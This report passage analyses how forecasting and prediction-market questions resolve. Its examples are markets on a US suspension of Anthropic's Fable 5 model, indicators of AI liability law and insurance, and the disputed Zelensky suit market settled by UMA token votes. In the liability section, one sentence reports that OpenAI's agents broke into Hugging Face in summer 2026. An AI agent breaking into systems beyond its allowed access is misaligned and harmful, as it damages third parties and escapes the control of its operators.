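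A resolvable question about why a model returned is much harder to write. FutureSearch put a 40% chance on Americans regaining access before, or without, Anthropic fully meeting the White House's broader demands, which included nearly "jailbreak-proof" safeguards. Anthropic then added its filter and, according to Steptoe, agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Whether this fully met the demands depends on what officials asked for in private, so well-informed people could easily disagree.

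### Contracts that expired on June 30

The government lifted the controls one day before Anthropic restored access, so contracts with the same deadline and almost the same subject resolved differently.

| Contract expiring on June 30 | Position at the deadline | Answer under its rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket: Fable 5 restored for US customers | Anthropic had promised access for the next day | No |
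| Polymarket: government rescinds its ban on foreign use of Fable 5 | Anthropic had announced that the controls were gone | Yes |
| Polymarket: Mythos 5 restored to at least one US partner | A set of US organisations had access again | Yes |
| Kalshi: Fable 5 restored "before July 1" | Anthropic had promised access for the next day | No |

These answers come from applying the rules to the dates. Orrery's snapshot of the first contract dates from June 24, and CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) shows the second as of June 16, so neither records a settlement. The rules still leave little room for argument. The access contract closed at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, before July 1 began in New York or San Francisco, so Anthropic's "tomorrow" was too late in either city.

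The contract on the order needed an official announcement that the government no longer required Anthropic to block all foreigners. Struct (2026) reproduces a version of the rule with a July 1 deadline. A partial lifting would have counted if some foreigners regained public access, but leaks and unnamed sources would not have. Anthropic's announcement on June 30 met this test if it came before 11:59 p.m. Eastern time.

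Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) records that the same question with a later deadline had resolved Yes by July 1. Its rule wrongly gives April as the release date of Mythos 5. The model Anthropic released that month was an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview. The mistake did no harm here, but a losing trader could dispute a resolution over a wrong date in the background.

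Kalshi's "before July 1" also looks much like Polymarket's "by July 1", but Polymarket's includes July 1 and so should have resolved Yes. On June 24, Polymarket's price was 65 cents for "by July 1" and 41 cents for "by June 30". Traders did not necessarily think the extra day raised the probability by 24 points, because they had traded only about $40 of the June 30 contract.

### A restoration that never happened

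In the second half of June, the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions incorrectly reported in two articles that Fable 5 had returned. One gave the date as June 18 and described controls based on nationality. The other, *Fable 5 API Is Back*, gave the date as June 19 and described tighter filters and new benchmark scores. The site corrected the June 18 claim in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) and withdrew the other article on June 22, because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended.

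The reports' detail made them look reliable, although a careful reader might have noticed that the second article counted nine days from June 12 to June 19, instead of seven. The false date also appeared in Octagon AI (2026), an automated analysis of Kalshi's prices from June 23. Octagon AI (2026) said that access was still disabled, but also that Anthropic had restored basic access on June 18, and used this to explain a fall in prices. The two sites repeated the same error, so their agreement did not confirm the date.

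The error could have changed the answer to the seven-day question to No, because a return on June 18 would have ended the suspension after six days.

Polymarket's rule made official information from Anthropic the primary source and said that a consensus of credible reporting "will also be used", without saying what to do if they conflicted. Kalshi accepted reports only from listed outlets and excluded those that merely referred to earlier publications. Its June 20 contract resolved No, so the false reports did not affect the settlement. A question writer could combine the two approaches:

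> The first source for whether the public can use the model is the company's status page, followed by a dated company statement, then reports by two international news agencies whose own reporters have used the model. The first source for what the government ordered is the published order, followed by a named official's statement, then the company's account. A lower source counts only if no higher one answers the question. Automated summaries and articles that rely only on other articles do not count.

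The rankings differ because Anthropic controls access to its model but did not issue the order. Most of what the public knows about the June 12 letter comes from Anthropic's description, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

### What the earlier signs were worth

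An event that has never happened still needs a starting probability. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of 1/(n + 2) for the next period after n periods without the event. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so by the end of May 2026 there had been 42 months without a known US order against a model on general sale. The rule gives 1/44, or about 2.3%, for June. It would give the same 2.3% to any other event that had not happened in that time, however implausible. The estimate is still better than zero, because no later evidence could raise a probability that starts at zero.

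Two signs available in May justified a somewhat higher estimate. The Pentagon dispute had shown that the administration would use unusual legal powers against Anthropic. Anthropic had also limited Mythos Preview to selected companies in April because the model found software flaws so easily, which gave officials a reason to worry about a public release of any similar model.

The executive order of June 2 is harder to interpret. It asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. FutureSearch describes it as avoiding mandatory licensing and new powers of suspension. So officials were worried about new models but had just chosen not to compel companies. Even a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which seems generous, would raise the probability from 2.3% to only 3.4%.

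Hindsight can change how an analyst interprets the executive order. After June 12 it looks like the first step towards the suspension, but if June had passed quietly, the same analyst would probably have cited it as proof that the government was content with voluntary measures. Analysts can guard against this by writing down the order's likelihood ratio before they know the outcome, and by checking how much evidence a confident forecast would have needed. Raising the forecast from 2.3% to 50% would have required signs with a combined likelihood ratio of 43, and the public signs fell far short of that.

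Jassy's call was probably the best early sign, but outsiders learned of it only after the suspension. Anthropic did not disclose until June 30 that it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. A list of early signs should give the date when each became public, so that it doesn't overstate how much lead time forecasters had.

Forecasters struggled to predict the timing even when they knew what to watch. On June 20, FutureSearch (2026) gave July 2 as its median date for the model's return, only a day late. But on the morning of June 30, three days after Mills reported that the model was on track to return, a contract on its return by July 3 cost about 24 cents. A day later it cost 99 cents, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* (2026).

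Customers had no notice on June 12, so a tripwire tied to the order would have been useless to them. They could only have prepared in advance for a small risk. For a firm that stood to lose $500,000 from a sudden stop, a 3.4% chance of an order in June justified spending up to $17,000 on a tested replacement, assuming any such order would affect its supplier.

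## Who pays for harm from AI: tracking a change in liability

Unlike the order against Fable 5, whose arrival Anthropic could time to the minute, a change in who pays for harm from AI will have no exact moment, because several groups bring it about separately. Legislators write the rules, judges interpret them, companies divide the costs in their contracts, and insurers choose what to cover. These groups can also move in opposite directions. In September 2026 US senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, and in October eight states sued OpenAI.

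This section tracks whether AI companies start paying for a larger share of the harm their products cause. Outsiders can't measure that share, because many lawsuits end in confidential settlements. A company may start paying more without any new law if it settles more often, and a stronger law may not help a victim if the company is uninsured and goes bankrupt.

### Four legal terms

Suppose a small firm sells an app, built on a large developer's AI model, that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. The app recommends ten times the right dose, and a user ends up in hospital.

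Under fault liability, the user must prove that the firm was careless, for instance by never testing the app on dosing questions, and that the carelessness caused the injury. Under strict product liability, the user must prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The firm then has to pay even if it tested the app carefully. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain claims if it meets conditions set in advance, such as publishing the model's known weaknesses.

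Federal preemption means that a US federal law overrides state law. It matters here because Americans bring most injury claims under state law. If Congress overrode the state law behind the user's claim without replacing it, the user would get no compensation, however bad the app was.

"Will Congress pass an AI liability law in 2027?" is a poor question because it would resolve Yes both for a law that gives victims new claims and for one that takes away their existing ones.

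### The European proposal that failed and the law that passed

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

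Suppose a software company had chosen "Will the EU adopt the AI Liability Directive before 2026?" as its only indicator in 2023. The answer was no, so the company might have concluded that its liability in Europe was not about to grow. But the EU had adopted a stricter law, the revised Product Liability Directive, on October 23, 2024. The law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes it as the EU's principal no-fault framework for harm from AI.

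The revised directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product, according to the law firm Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Manufacturers are liable for defects regardless of fault. Covington (2025), another law firm, notes that this includes defects that arise after the sale while the manufacturer still controls the product, such as those caused by its failure to provide a security update.

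Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect is likely. The directive therefore gives victims the same kind of help with evidence as the failed proposal, and applies it to strict liability claims.

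A better question in 2023 would have been: "Will the EU adopt a law before 2026 that lets people injured by defective AI software claim compensation from its maker without proving fault?" It would have resolved Yes in October 2024, more than three months before the Commission announced the withdrawal. The question describes what victims would gain, so it doesn't depend on which bill lawmakers choose.

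The word "injured" matters because the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses for a customer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), or property and data that people use only for work. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A business in that position would probably have no claim under the directive.

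Members of the European Parliament argued over such gaps on October 22, 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That reply doesn't quite answer the objection, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate victims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the further problem of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to one AI product.

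Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wants the old directive back, while van Sparrentak wants a new act. Forecasters could easily repeat the mistake of 2023 by asking whether the Commission will "revive the AI Liability Directive", because that wording would not cover a new act that did the same job under another name.

### Five laws, five days before the deadline

An EU directive requires governments to change national law but doesn't by itself give an injured person a claim against a private company, so the adoption of the revised directive in 2024 was only an early step. All 27 member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. At least five had enacted a law by December 4.

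| Position | Member states |
| --- | --- |
| Law enacted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| No law by late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania, Slovenia |
| Draft ready by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden |
| First steps taken by late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

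The last three rows come from a survey by a third law firm, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Some of those states may have acted since then, so the total may be higher than five. The Dutch bill, for instance, was in parliament and expected to be adopted in the autumn.

"Transposed" also needs a definition. Croatia's parliament passed its law on June 19, and the official gazette published it on June 29, according to Wolf Theiss. Reed Smith gives July 7 and mentions that Croatia notified the Commission. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), a Bundestag notice, announced in September that members would vote on October 8. They passed the law that day, but it didn't appear in the federal law gazette until October 27. A question with an October 15 deadline would have resolved Yes if it asked whether the Bundestag had passed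 the law and No if it asked whether the law had been published.

The directive's original text applied to products that reached the market after December 9, which left out December 9 itself. Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this to "after December 8".

If a state passes its law late, the wording of its draft determines which products the new rules cover. Bulgaria's draft would apply to products sold from December 9, even if parliament passes it months later. Slovenia's would apply only to products that reach the market after the law takes effect, so the old rules could still govern an insulin app first sold there in January. But a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so the app might not stay under the old rules for long.

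Governments often miss the deadlines for transposing EU directives. The European Commission (2026) records that only 8 states had fully transposed a directive on access to financial information 79 days after its deadline. For an amendment to the rules on securities trading, the European Commission's *Transposition status* (2026) shows that 18 states had done so after 127 days. March 31, 2027, falls 112 days after the product liability deadline. Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that between 8 and 18 states will have finished by then. It is therefore uncertain whether at least 14 will have, which makes the question worth asking.

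A low total in March would be weak evidence of opposition to AI liability, since a busy parliament can wait until the Commission responds to the missed deadline. The Commission's first response is a letter that gives the government two months to reply. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes a batch of such letters from September, including 18 over electricity market rules.

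### Whether a chatbot is a product

U.S. judges have to decide whether existing rules on defective products apply to chatbots. An early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about its ideas or expressions.

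The question "Will a US court rule that a chatbot is a product before 2026?" could have resolved Yes on that decision. But at that stage of a lawsuit the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia's claims could go ahead, not that the app was defective. Other courts didn't have to follow her decision. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

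The settlement shows why court rulings and payments need separate indicators. An indicator that required a court to order payment would have stayed at No, although the families presumably received money. One that counted settlements would have resolved Yes, but companies also settle weak claims to avoid legal costs and bad publicity.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. They claimed that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent, a form of fault liability. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. If a jury in such a case found only negligence, AI companies could expect to pay more, but the verdict would not settle whether a chatbot is a product. The resolution criteria should therefore specify whether a win on either ground counts.

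In another case, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A ruling for OpenAI on those grounds would matter for suits over crimes that users commit, but would not affect most claims about defective design.

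New lawsuits are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from mid-October 2026. An indicator such as "ten new suits against one AI developer in a month" would have resolved Yes within days. But the eight state suits are closer to one decision than to eight, because the attorneys general coordinated them and used the same counsel, and the complaints share large identical passages.

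The same week, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits of its own in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix also suggest that the states' settlement with Meta in August may have encouraged the attorneys general to act against other technology companies. If so, part of the increase had little to do with AI.

### State laws and federal drafts

Two state laws that took effect on January 1, 2026, show why an indicator has to define a change in liability carefully. California no longer lets defendants defend themselves by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but victims must still prove the rest of their case. Texas gives companies a defence under its AI law if they follow a recognised framework for managing risk, and lets only the state's attorney general enforce that law. This safe harbour covers the state's own penalties, and an injured Texan can still sue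 under ordinary injury law.

Members of Congress have proposed both narrowing and expanding AI developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would create a safe harbour from liability for developers whose AI tools are used by professionals such as doctors, provided the developers publish specified information about their models. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

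A House draft of June 4, 2026, is harder to classify. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it together. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law applies to carmakers and chatbot makers alike, so it doesn't obviously target AI development. Congress could pass this draft and leave claims like the Raines' intact.

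A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If passed, it could make it easier or harder for victims to win compensation, depending on whether they could sue for a breach of the new duty and which state claims survived. An indicator for such a bill should be based on the clause on damages claims, not the bill's title.

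Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. A question tied to an old bill number would then resolve No even if Congress passed the same text in the spring.

### Insurance exclusions and contract terms

Insurers and contract lawyers may react before courts do, because they have to allocate next year's risks now. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies policy forms to many US insurers, gave them standard wording for optional generative AI exclusions in general liability policies.

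These exclusions are a plausible early sign of more liability, because insurers have little reason to exclude a loss they never expect to pay for. They also affect who pays. If the insurance policy of the firm behind the insulin app had such an exclusion, the firm would have to compensate the user out of its own funds.

But insurers may exclude AI because they don't have enough past claims to set a price, or because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. They may also want to sell the cover separately, as they did with cyberattacks. By May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to offer policies for losses from faulty AI tools through a company called Armilla. Verisk's exclusions are optional, so their existence is much weaker evidence than large insurers deciding to use them.

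Contracts can shift costs through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal claims. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each offered one to business customers in autumn 2023, for copyright claims over what their AI produced. Artists and authors had already started suing AI companies, so the indemnities were a response to that litigation and gave no early warning of it. Because they cover copyright claims, they would not help the makers of the insulin app with a claim over an overdose.

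Other terms shift costs to the customer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its client to bear losses caused by the bank's AI agent. A company has less freedom to do this where the EU directive applies. Wolf Theiss notes that under Austria's draft, a company cannot exclude or limit its liability in advance. The company can still arrange for a supplier to reimburse it, so Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnities and insurance before the new rules apply.

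### Eight indicators for both directions

Each event in this table must happen in 2027 unless its row gives another date. A "developer" is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to the public or businesses. The lead times are rough estimates of how long the change in who pays would take to become clear.

| Indicator and threshold | AI companies pay | Source | Likely lead time | Strongest innocent explanation |
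| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. At least 14 EU states have notified full transposition of the Product Liability Directive by March 31 | More | The Commission's transposition records | 2 to 4 years | Governments are obeying a deadline set in 2024 |
| B. A US appeals court rules that a chatbot is a product under strict liability law | More | The published opinion | 1 to 3 years | The ruling depends on one state's unusual law |
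| C. A US jury awards at least $1 million against a developer for a death or injury | More | The court's record of the verdict | Up to 2 years | The jury sympathised with one family |
| D. Three of the ten largest US liability insurers make an exclusion for AI injuries standard | More | Filings with state insurance regulators | 1 to 3 years | Insurers can't price the risk or want to sell separate cover |
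| E. Anthropic, Google or OpenAI extends its standard customer indemnity to bodily injury | More | A dated copy of the terms | 1 to 2 years | The company wants to win customers from a rival |
| F. Congress enacts a law that bars injury claims against developers under state law | Less | The statute | Under a year | The same law creates an equally good federal claim |
| G. Three US states enact safe harbours from injury claims for developers | Less | The states' published laws | 1 to 2 years | The conditions are so strict that few developers qualify |
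| H. A US appeals court rules that free speech law protects a chatbot's output from an injury claim | Less | The published opinion | 1 to 3 years | The conversation was unusually close to fiction or politics |

Several rows need further rules before strangers can resolve them. In row C, the award should count even if a judge later reduces it, because otherwise an appeal could delay the answer for years. Row D needs a named ranking of insurers and its year. The exclusion should count only if it applies to new policies by default, so that an option nobody uses can't produce a Yes.

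Evidence from Europe would be more informative than row A, but it would come much later. Covington notes that member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts in cases under the directive, so the indicator "A court of appeal orders an AI company to pay under the new law" would have a good resolution source. But the product must have reached the market after December 8, 2026, and then harmed someone, and the case must have gone through at least two courts. Such a judgment is unlikely before 2029, so it would confirm the shift too late to serve as an early warning.

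### Why "any three of eight" gives false alarms

Suppose the makers of the insulin app decided to buy expensive extra insurance as soon as any three of these eight indicators occurred. They would have to buy it even if Congress barred state claims, three states created safe harbours and an appeals court ruled that chatbot output is protected speech, although all three events would reduce their risk of liability. They need to count indicators of rising liability separately from indicators of falling liability.

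Separate counts don't solve the problem of shared causes. To see how large the problem is, suppose eight indicators all point to more liability. Each has a 60% chance of occurring if the shift is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 6. The firm initially puts the chance of the shift at 10%. If the indicators are otherwise independent, the rule works very well. At least three occur in 95% of cases with the shift and 3.8% of cases without it, so seeing at least three raises the chance of the shift to 73%.

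Now suppose that four of the eight always occur together because one event causes them all. Each indicator still has the same 60% and 10% chances when considered alone. But a single event is now enough to satisfy the rule:

- With the shift, the four occur together 60% of the time. In the remaining 40%, at least three of the other four occur 47.5% of the time. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 79%.
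- Without the shift, the same calculation gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0037 = 10.3%.

The firm could instead treat the four linked indicators as one group and each of the others as its own group, for a total of five.

| Rule | Warning if the shift is coming | Warning if it isn't | Chance of the shift after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any three of eight, all independent | 95% | 3.8% | 73% |
| Any three of eight, four with one cause | 79% | 10.3% | 46% |
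| Any two of five groups | 91% | 8.1% | 55% |
| Any three of five groups | 68% | 0.9% | 90% |

One indicator would raise the chance to 40%, and three that share a cause are only slightly better. Grouping helps, but the firm still has to choose between recall and false alarms. If the extra insurance is cheap compared with an uninsured claim, the firm should prefer a threshold of two groups. If a warning would make it withdraw the app, a threshold of three would be wiser.

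Rows B to E could plausibly share a cause in this way. One large verdict would satisfy row C. The developer would appeal, which could lead to the ruling in row B. Meanwhile, insurers would rewrite their policies, and a rival developer would offer a wider indemnity to reassure its customers. The four would not always occur together, since an insurer might dismiss the verdict as a fluke. The true value of three such indicators is therefore between 46% and 73% in this example.

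Row A is weak evidence because most governments will transpose the directive eventually, whether or not courts later make AI companies pay much. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the firm should leave it out of the count and use it to decide when to check its contracts in each country.

That leaves one group for courts (B and C) and another for insurers and contracts (D and E). The firm could get a quote for separate AI insurance when an indicator in either group occurs, and buy it when indicators in both groups have occurred. If an insurer's filing or a developer's announcement cites a verdict as its reason, the two should count as one event. The firm should review the decision whenever row F, G or H occurs, rather than subtract it from the total. One federal law that bars state claims could matter more than several verdicts under state law.

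## The Zelensky suit market and the record of disputed questions

A statute or a court opinion would settle most of the liability indicators. Traders on Polymarket had no such document to rely on in summer 2025, when they bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The market's rule didn't define "suit", and he wore something that many people called a suit and many others didn't. Trading had reached $242 million by July 8, when the market settled as No.

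### Clothes as a sign of peace

Zelensky had made wearing a suit an indicator of the war's end. He had avoided formal suits since Russia's 2022 invasion to show solidarity with soldiers and civilians, according to Peaster's *Polymarket's Suit Saga* (2025). On February 28, 2025, a reporter in the Oval Office asked why he wasn't wearing one, and he said he would wear a *kostyum* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. When Polymarket opened its first suit market on April 17, with a deadline of May 31, traders treated it as a bet on peace and paid about 6 cents for a Yes share.

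Whether Zelensky wore a suit was a poor indicator of peace even before the dispute began, because a president can wear a suit to a summit while the war continues.

Polymarket opened the second market on May 22, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Under its rule, which appears in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, the answer would be Yes if Zelensky was photographed or filmed "wearing a suit" between May 22 and June 30, Eastern time. The images had to be authentic and had to be taken and released within those dates, which ruled out AI forgeries and old photographs, but the rule did not define a suit. The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting". Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before June?* shows that the first market had used the same wording with different dates.

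On May 28, when both markets were open, Zelensky appeared in Berlin in a black jacket and trousers. The press paid little attention to his clothes, and the first market settled as No. On June 24 he went to the NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers, without a tie. Polymarket Guide says he wore the Berlin outfit again, while DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* calls it only similar. Observers also disagreed about whether the jacket and trousers matched. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* says they appeared to be the same fabric, but *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some people rejected the outfit partly because it was not a matching set.

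This time the press did notice. DL News found that most of the outlets covering the event said he had worn a suit.

### The press as judge or as witness

The sentence about credible reporting has two possible meanings. One is that the outfit counts as a suit if reporters call it one, in which case the answer was Yes. Calvin Hamilton, a member of the community that rules on Polymarket's disputes, read it this way and told the others that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit".

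Alternatively, the press might only establish what Zelensky wore and when, and someone else would decide whether those clothes were a suit. That leaves the answer open. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

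Traders who wanted a No relied heavily on precedent, since the first market had already rejected much the same clothes. But that precedent is strong only if press reports are treated as evidence of whether the clothes were a suit. If the outcome depends on what the press called them, the two markets could properly settle differently, because few reporters had described the Berlin outfit and many described the one in The Hague.

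The author could have avoided the dispute by deciding what the question was for:

| What the author wants to know | What would count as Yes | Answer for June 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Zelensky return to formal Western dress? | A jacket with lapels, matching trousers, a collared shirt and a tie | No, because he wore no tie |
| Did the press say that he wore a suit? | Three of five named news organisations call the outfit a suit in their own reporting | Probably Yes |
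| Is the war over? | Ukraine and Russia both announce a ceasefire with no end date | No |

Polymarket used nearly the same phrase in its rules for the questions on ChatGPT advertising and the return of Fable 5. The phrase caused no problems there, but it is riskier in a question whose answer depends on a loosely used word such as "ban".

### How UMA settles a dispute

Polymarket leaves disputes of this kind to UMA, a system of programs on a blockchain whose token holders vote on what happened. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, and Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describe the process:

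1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond. The newest version of the system can restrict this step to an approved list of proposers.
2. Other people have a fixed period, between two hours and two days, to challenge the answer. If nobody does, it stands.
3. The first challenge cancels the proposal and starts a new round, so that people can correct a simple mistake without a vote.
4. A challenge in the new round can send the question to the token holders. They vote in secret, with more weight for those who have staked more tokens, and the result comes within about two to four days. Those who vote against the majority lose some of their stake.
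5. The voters can choose Yes, No, an even split or "too early". The first three end the matter, but "too early" sends the question back for another proposal.

The "too early" option explains why the suit market needed three votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Date of dispute | Winning answer | Share for the winner | Share for Yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
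| June 25 | Too early | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| June 30 | Too early | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| July 4 | No | 93.25% | 5.44% |

In June, a voter who thought Zelensky had not worn a suit couldn't properly choose No, because he still had time to wear one. The Defiant reports that the market "originally" resolved to Yes on July 1, but this evidently refers to a proposal that someone then challenged.

According to The Defiant, more than 57% of the trading, or about $138 million, took place in the final six days, after the period covered by the rule had ended. Those traders already knew what Zelensky had worn, so they were betting on how the token holders would vote, and the price gave no information about the war and very little about his clothes. Yes shares never rose above 20 cents in those six days, which suggests that most of the money was bet on the voters repeating their earlier decision.

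### The charge of manipulation

Traders who lost money accused "whales", the largest holders of UMA's token, of fixing the result. DL News notes that little prevents large holders from secretly colluding with bettors on an ambiguous market. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision.

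A recent settlement had also given reason for suspicion. In March 2025, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States settled as Yes although the two countries had no agreement. *SoK* cites that market as an example of how smaller holders may be afraid to vote for the right answer if large holders visibly back a wrong one early in the vote.

Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, replied that he had seen no evidence of collusion and called the accusations meritless. He argued that token holders want their tokens to rise in value, and that manipulating the system would make the tokens worthless. The Defiant also reported that there was no proof of manipulation.

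Lambur's point about incentives is weaker than it sounds. All of UMA's tokens were worth about $95 million at the time, so a 5% holding was worth about $4.75 million. If a scandal cut the price by a fifth, the holder would lose less than $1 million, and they could in principle win more than that on a single large market.

The lopsided votes also leave manipulation possible but unproven. Even if the thirteen largest wallets had 65% of the votes in July and all chose No for corrupt reasons, No would still have needed about four-fifths of the other votes to reach 93.25%. Those voters may have honestly agreed or followed the expected majority to avoid the penalty. The vague rule makes manipulation hard to detect because an honest voter also had good reasons to choose No. A corrupt vote would be much easier to detect if the rule had a clear answer.

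### One halftime show, two settlements

Kalshi uses staff review instead of a token vote. Its employees check the outcome against sources named in advance in the contract, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases, according to Kota.

The two systems reached different results over the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. Both platforms had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform. She danced among other celebrity guests during Bad Bunny's show but had no song of her own, and viewers disagreed about whether this was a performance. Polymarket settled its market as Yes. Kalshi judged the outcome ambiguous and paid 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, the last prices before it stopped trading.

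A trader who bought Yes on Kalshi for 30 cents and No on Polymarket for 65 cents would have lost 69 of the 95 cents. The trade looked like a safe profit because one of the two shares should have paid a dollar whatever happened, but the Kalshi share paid 26 cents and the Polymarket share paid nothing.

Two contracts that settle the same way may still have different rules. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Two Models of Event Finality*, explains that the rules may treat a postponement or a correction differently, which nobody notices if neither occurs. Nechepurenko therefore declines to compare how quickly the platforms settle until someone has matched contracts whose rules agree. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) describes two markets on the highest temperature in New York City, where Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one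 at LaGuardia Airport. Someone who averages the prices of two markets on the same AI event may likewise be averaging answers to two different questions.

### How common disputes are

Published counts of Polymarket disputes range from about 0.2% to 1.5%, depending on what researchers count and when.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* | 2,358 disputed markets | Not stated for this count | Under 1% of markets settled through UMA |
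| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposals | To September 1, 2026 | 0.2% |
| Nechepurenko | 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals | To November 30, 2025 | 1.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | 558 disputed markets out of 140,582 | To October 27, 2025 | 0.4% |
| Kota | Disputed proposals across UMA, not only on Polymarket | Undated | About 1.5% |

One market can produce several disputes, as the suit market did, so the number of disputes is larger than the number of disputed markets. Wen and colleagues took their figure from a status field in Polymarket's data, while Nechepurenko read the blockchain, which records every dispute. The two studies end only five weeks apart, but Nechepurenko's total is almost three times as large, so the status field probably misses some disputes.

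Much of the remaining difference comes from Polymarket's growth. Nechepurenko's figures imply that people disputed 2.6% of first proposals under the second version of Polymarket's system and 0.3% under the fourth. Proposals then grew enormously in 2026, while disputes grew much more slowly. Most of Polymarket's markets are about sports or cryptocurrency prices, and a league table or a price feed settles most of those without argument.

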